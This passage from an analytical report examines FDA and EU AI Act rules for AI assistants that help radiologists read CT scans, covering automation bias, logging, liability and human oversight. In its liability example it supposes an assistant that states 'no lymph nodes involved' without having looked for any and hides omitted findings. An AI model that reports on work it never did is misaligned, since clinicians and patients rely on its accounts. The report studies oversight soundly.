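For lung nodules on CT, the section number doesn't distinguish detection software from ordinary image-processing software. The detection section names lung nodules on X-rays but not on CT. FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database places software that highlights nodules on chest CT under § 892.2050, the section for image management, and lists nine clearances from seven manufacturers. Ordinary image-processing software falls under the same section and is also class II, according to FDA's *Product Classification* database.

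Only the product code separates the nodule detector (OEB) from ordinary processing (LLZ). A hospital buying a viewer assistant should therefore ask for its product code and intended use. FDA may have cleared an LLZ product to align scans without considering whether it finds nodules.

### Why a checkable assistant is still a device

US law exempts some decision support software from FDA review if it meets four conditions. The first is that the software doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image. Another is that the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A trace that lets clinicians check everything an assistant does is therefore not enough on its own to exempt the assistant.

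FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January, lists software that determines the size, shape or location of a suspected nodule as an example that fails this first condition. An assistant that picks slices for their content therefore remains a device, however good its trace is.

In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Carey quotes Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, who expected the update to have little effect on traditional radiology AI for the same reason. Lotter was commenting on the 6 January version, which the later one replaced.

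The exemption could still cover part of what an assistant does. FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for software that turns a radiologist's own findings into a draft summary with a recommended diagnosis, as long as the recommendation follows clinical guidelines and a clinician finalises it. The rules apply if the software also analyses the images to produce the findings. For the former smoker, the exemption could cover drafting a summary from the radiologist's entry "one enlarged node beside the windpipe", but not searching the images for the node.

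FDA also warns in the guidance that automation bias grows when a decision is urgent, which is why it says exempt software must give the clinician time and information to judge for herself. It recommends that such software point out missing or unexpected inputs and put the most important information first. The guidance isn't binding, and this advice is for software that doesn't analyse images, but it would also be good advice for a viewer assistant, which could warn that nobody has opened the soft-tissue window.

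### What the developer has to prove

The special controls for detection software require the developer to test it with readers and show that they perform better with the software than without it when they follow the instructions. For software that both detects and diagnoses, the test readers must resemble the intended users in training, certification and years of experience. The developer also has to test the software alone and, if it displays the locations of findings, measure how accurate those locations are.

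This is stricter than the benchmarks described earlier, which scored models working without a clinician. A developer who submitted only a localization score of 0.48 would not have shown whether radiologists read images better with the assistant.

A reader test can still hide the harm from omissions, because it usually reports an average. Suppose an assistant shows 80% of lesions. As in the earlier rough calculation, it raises detection by 15 percentage points for the lesions it shows and lowers it by 32 for those it leaves out. The overall change is

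$$0.8 \times 15 - 0.2 \times 32 = 5.6$$

With the assistant, radiologists would find 5.6 more lesions in every 100, and a large enough test would show an overall improvement. But for one lesion in five, the patient would have been better off if the radiologist had worked alone.

The developer has to break the results down by factors such as lesion and organ characteristics, which might reveal poor results for small nodules. The special controls don't specifically list a comparison between lesions the software showed and lesions it left out. FDA could ask for one, and it would add little work because any reader test of a slice-picking assistant already produces the data.

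The test also covers only a short period before the product goes on sale. It compares how radiologists read with and without the assistant during that period, so it can't show how years of daily use would affect their unaided reading.

The other safeguard is product labelling, which has to describe the intended reading protocol, the training users need and the situations in which the software may fail. An assistant's label could therefore require radiologists to search the whole study before they open the selection, as the protocol in the previous section does.

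FDA's definitions say that detection software is not intended to replace the radiologist's review, and that combined detection and diagnosis software is not intended to replace a complete review. An assistant marketed as letting radiologists stop after five slices would probably fall outside both definitions. Under US law, a new type of device is in class III unless FDA reclassifies it or finds it equivalent to an existing device, so the developer would face a much more demanding FDA review.

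That gives developers a strong reason to describe the assistant as an aid. The definition has less effect on how people use the assistant, because it depends on what the manufacturer intends. A radiologist with 30 scans waiting can stop after five slices regardless of how the assistant is labelled.

### The retraining that FDA declined to require

In 2020, FDA moved detection software for several uses, including breast cancer on mammograms and lung nodules on X-rays, from class III to class II. FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) records its replies to public comments. One commenter wanted three more controls: data collected after the software went on sale, periodic retraining of clinicians, and a quality assurance process for each device.

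FDA rejected all three as special controls. It said it had regulated this software for nearly 20 years without requiring post-approval studies and had received no medical device reports about it in the past ten. It considered the description of user training required on the label sufficient to deal with misuse. It agreed that quality assurance checks are helpful but left the methods to manufacturers. FDA can still order surveillance of a class II device after sale under certain conditions.

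The absence of reports is weak evidence about over-reliance. A hospital is likely to report software that crashes or displays the wrong patient. But if a radiologist overlooks a nodule that the software didn't mark, she and her colleagues will probably consider it her own miss rather than a device problem. Ten years without a report is therefore to be expected whether such misses are rare or common.

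The retraining that the commenter proposed wouldn't have protected unaided skill either. It was meant to ensure that clinicians understood the software and followed the right reading protocol. A radiologist could pass such a course every year while her ability to find a 5 mm nodule without the software declined.

FDA requires more evidence about users for software that guides the taking of images, such as tools that coach a novice through an ultrasound scan. The developer must provide usability tests showing that the training program works and discuss the risks that arise from how people use the software. Similar tests for a viewer assistant could check whether trained radiologists notice a missing region, though these tests would also take place before sale.

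### The EU's duties on logs and human oversight

Elnaeem notes that the European Union's AI Act classifies most AI used in medical devices as high-risk and explicitly requires human oversight of it. The Act treats medical AI as high-risk when the device needs an independent assessment before sale, so whether a viewer assistant is high-risk depends largely on the EU's Medical Device Regulation.

Article 12, one of the three articles most relevant to viewer assistants, requires that a high-risk system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. A trace does this, but the article doesn't specify that an image viewer's log should include the sampling step or the regions the assistant never displayed. A log that read only "scroll, 300 slices" could comply with the article's wording and still mislead the radiologist.

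Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer has to be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design should also help the overseer stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

Awareness of automation bias is unlikely to be enough. In the experiments described earlier, wrong output misled even people who had been told to ignore it and doctors who had been trained in AI. A hospital could satisfy the wording of Article 14 with a training slide about the bias and see little change in what its radiologists miss. Hiding the selection until the radiologist has recorded her own findings would serve the article's purpose better, but the article doesn't require it.

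Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use a system, such as hospitals. A hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also keep the logs it controls for an appropriate period of at least six months.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. The Act as adopted in 2024 put medical devices in that group, so the August 2028 date probably applies to viewer assistants.

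### What professional bodies add

Professional statements deal more directly with working conditions. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, the five radiology societies warn that automation bias may be stronger when a radiologist is tired or a department is short of staff. A department also has most reason to buy an assistant under these conditions. A hospital that installs one because it can't fill its posts may have nobody with time to supervise it.

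The societies want users to learn the limits of AI. They want hospitals to test it on their own patients before introducing it, and to monitor it afterwards for drops in accuracy. When a model's workings are hard to explain, the societies suggest it may need stronger evidence of performance, including tests on data from other hospitals and in real clinical use. This advice suits viewer assistants, since a log of viewer steps doesn't show why the model gave its answer.

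They also warn against giving radiologists ever more complex interfaces. A detailed display of the trace could become one of these.

Elnaeem wants sonographers to document when and how AI contributed to an examination. For a PET/CT, the report could include a line such as "Key slices selected by software; full study searched by radiologist." The next doctor would then know what the report is based on. But a template could insert the line automatically, in which case it wouldn't be evidence that anyone had searched the full study.

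The same review cites a call within the ultrasound profession for training that preserves unaided competence while teaching people about AI. This comes closer to addressing deskilling than the US special controls do. But training alone can't show that people have kept that competence, so a profession also needs to test them regularly without the assistant. The PERFORMS scheme in UK breast screening shows that regular testing of readers is practical, at least where everyone reads the same kind of image.

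### Who answers for a missed lymph node

Suppose the assistant in the former smoker's case reports "no lymph nodes involved" without looking for any. The radiologist checks its five slices, agrees and signs. Surgeons remove the tumour, and a year later doctors learn that the node beside the windpipe contained cancer all along.

Elnaeem notes that no current framework transfers any share of accountability to software, and that medico-legal analyses consistently place responsibility on the human operator and the supervising clinician. The five societies add that liability may extend to the developer and to the hospital that introduced the system. These positions are compatible because the people and companies behind software can be held to account even though the software can't. Elnaeem warns that the rules on who signs and who is accountable differ between countries, so the case can only illustrate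 the arguments.

The radiologist is the obvious person to blame because she signed the report. She had the whole CT available, and finding enlarged nodes is part of reading it. She would argue that the hospital set up the viewer to open at five slices and scheduled too little time to look at anything else. The hospital might reply that the label required a full search. If the developer had advertised faster reading from those slices alone, that marketing would weaken the protection the label gives it.

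The stored trace could help or harm any of them:

- It shows that the assistant viewed 30 of 300 slices, all in the lung window. This supports a claim that the software had no basis for its statement about the nodes.
- If the viewer displayed that coverage to the radiologist, the same entry suggests that she had a warning and ignored it.
- If the viewer also logged her own scrolling, the record might show that she never opened the soft-tissue window. It might equally show that she went through the whole chest twice and misjudged the node, which is an ordinary error of interpretation.
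- If the assistant had marked the node and then discarded it, and the display hid this from her, the fault lies more with the design.

A trace can therefore protect a careful radiologist better than her memory of one scan among thousands. But the trace can also make a miss seem less excusable than it was. A reviewer who knows where the cancer was can go straight to the slice, see the node and wonder how anyone overlooked it. In a fairer review, radiologists who don't know the outcome would read the scan mixed in with others.

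If a radiologist's scrolling is logged and she expects a court to examine the log, she may run quickly through every slice just to fill in the scroll bar. That would make the record look better without benefiting the patient.

The AI Act's minimum for keeping logs is six months, but in this case the error came to light after a year. A hospital that deleted the log at six months would still have the CT and the signed report, but no record of what the assistant had shown. It would make more sense to keep the log as long as the images.

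### Naming an overseer and giving her the means

A hospital can meet a duty to assign human oversight by naming the radiologist in a document, but her ability to find an omission depends on her time, skill and access to the images.

In the British lung screening trial, radiologists working alone took 9.1 minutes per scan. If a hospital expects the assistant to halve that time and schedules 13 scans an hour, the overseer has about 4.6 minutes for each. She may be fully qualified and authorized to override the assistant, but she doesn't have time to search the whole chest and compare the results. The AI Act's duty to support overseers could be read to include giving them enough time, but the article sets no minimum. A hospital could set its own minimum by timing full searches before it fixes the schedule.

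Competence is harder to keep up to date. A certificate shows that a radiologist could read a chest CT when she qualified, and a course record shows that she has learned how the assistant works. Neither measures what she can find today with the assistant switched off. If her skill has declined, the hospital's oversight is weaker, even though all its documents are still correct.

Access to the images seems the easiest condition to satisfy, because the hospital's archive normally stores the full CT. But a radiologist will check the full study less often if she has to close the assistant's layout, find the original series and set up two windows than if she can open it with a single click. She also needs the CT and PET unaltered by the assistant. If she can open only a fused image with faulty alignment, she can't see what is wrong with it, even though she has the authority to reject it.

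Regulators or accreditation bodies could instead ask hospitals for results, so that a name on a form would no longer be enough to pass. Each year, a hospital might report what share of the omissions planted in archived scans its radiologists caught, and how well they read a test set unaided. Small departments would need to pool their figures, and hospitals might coach staff for the test.
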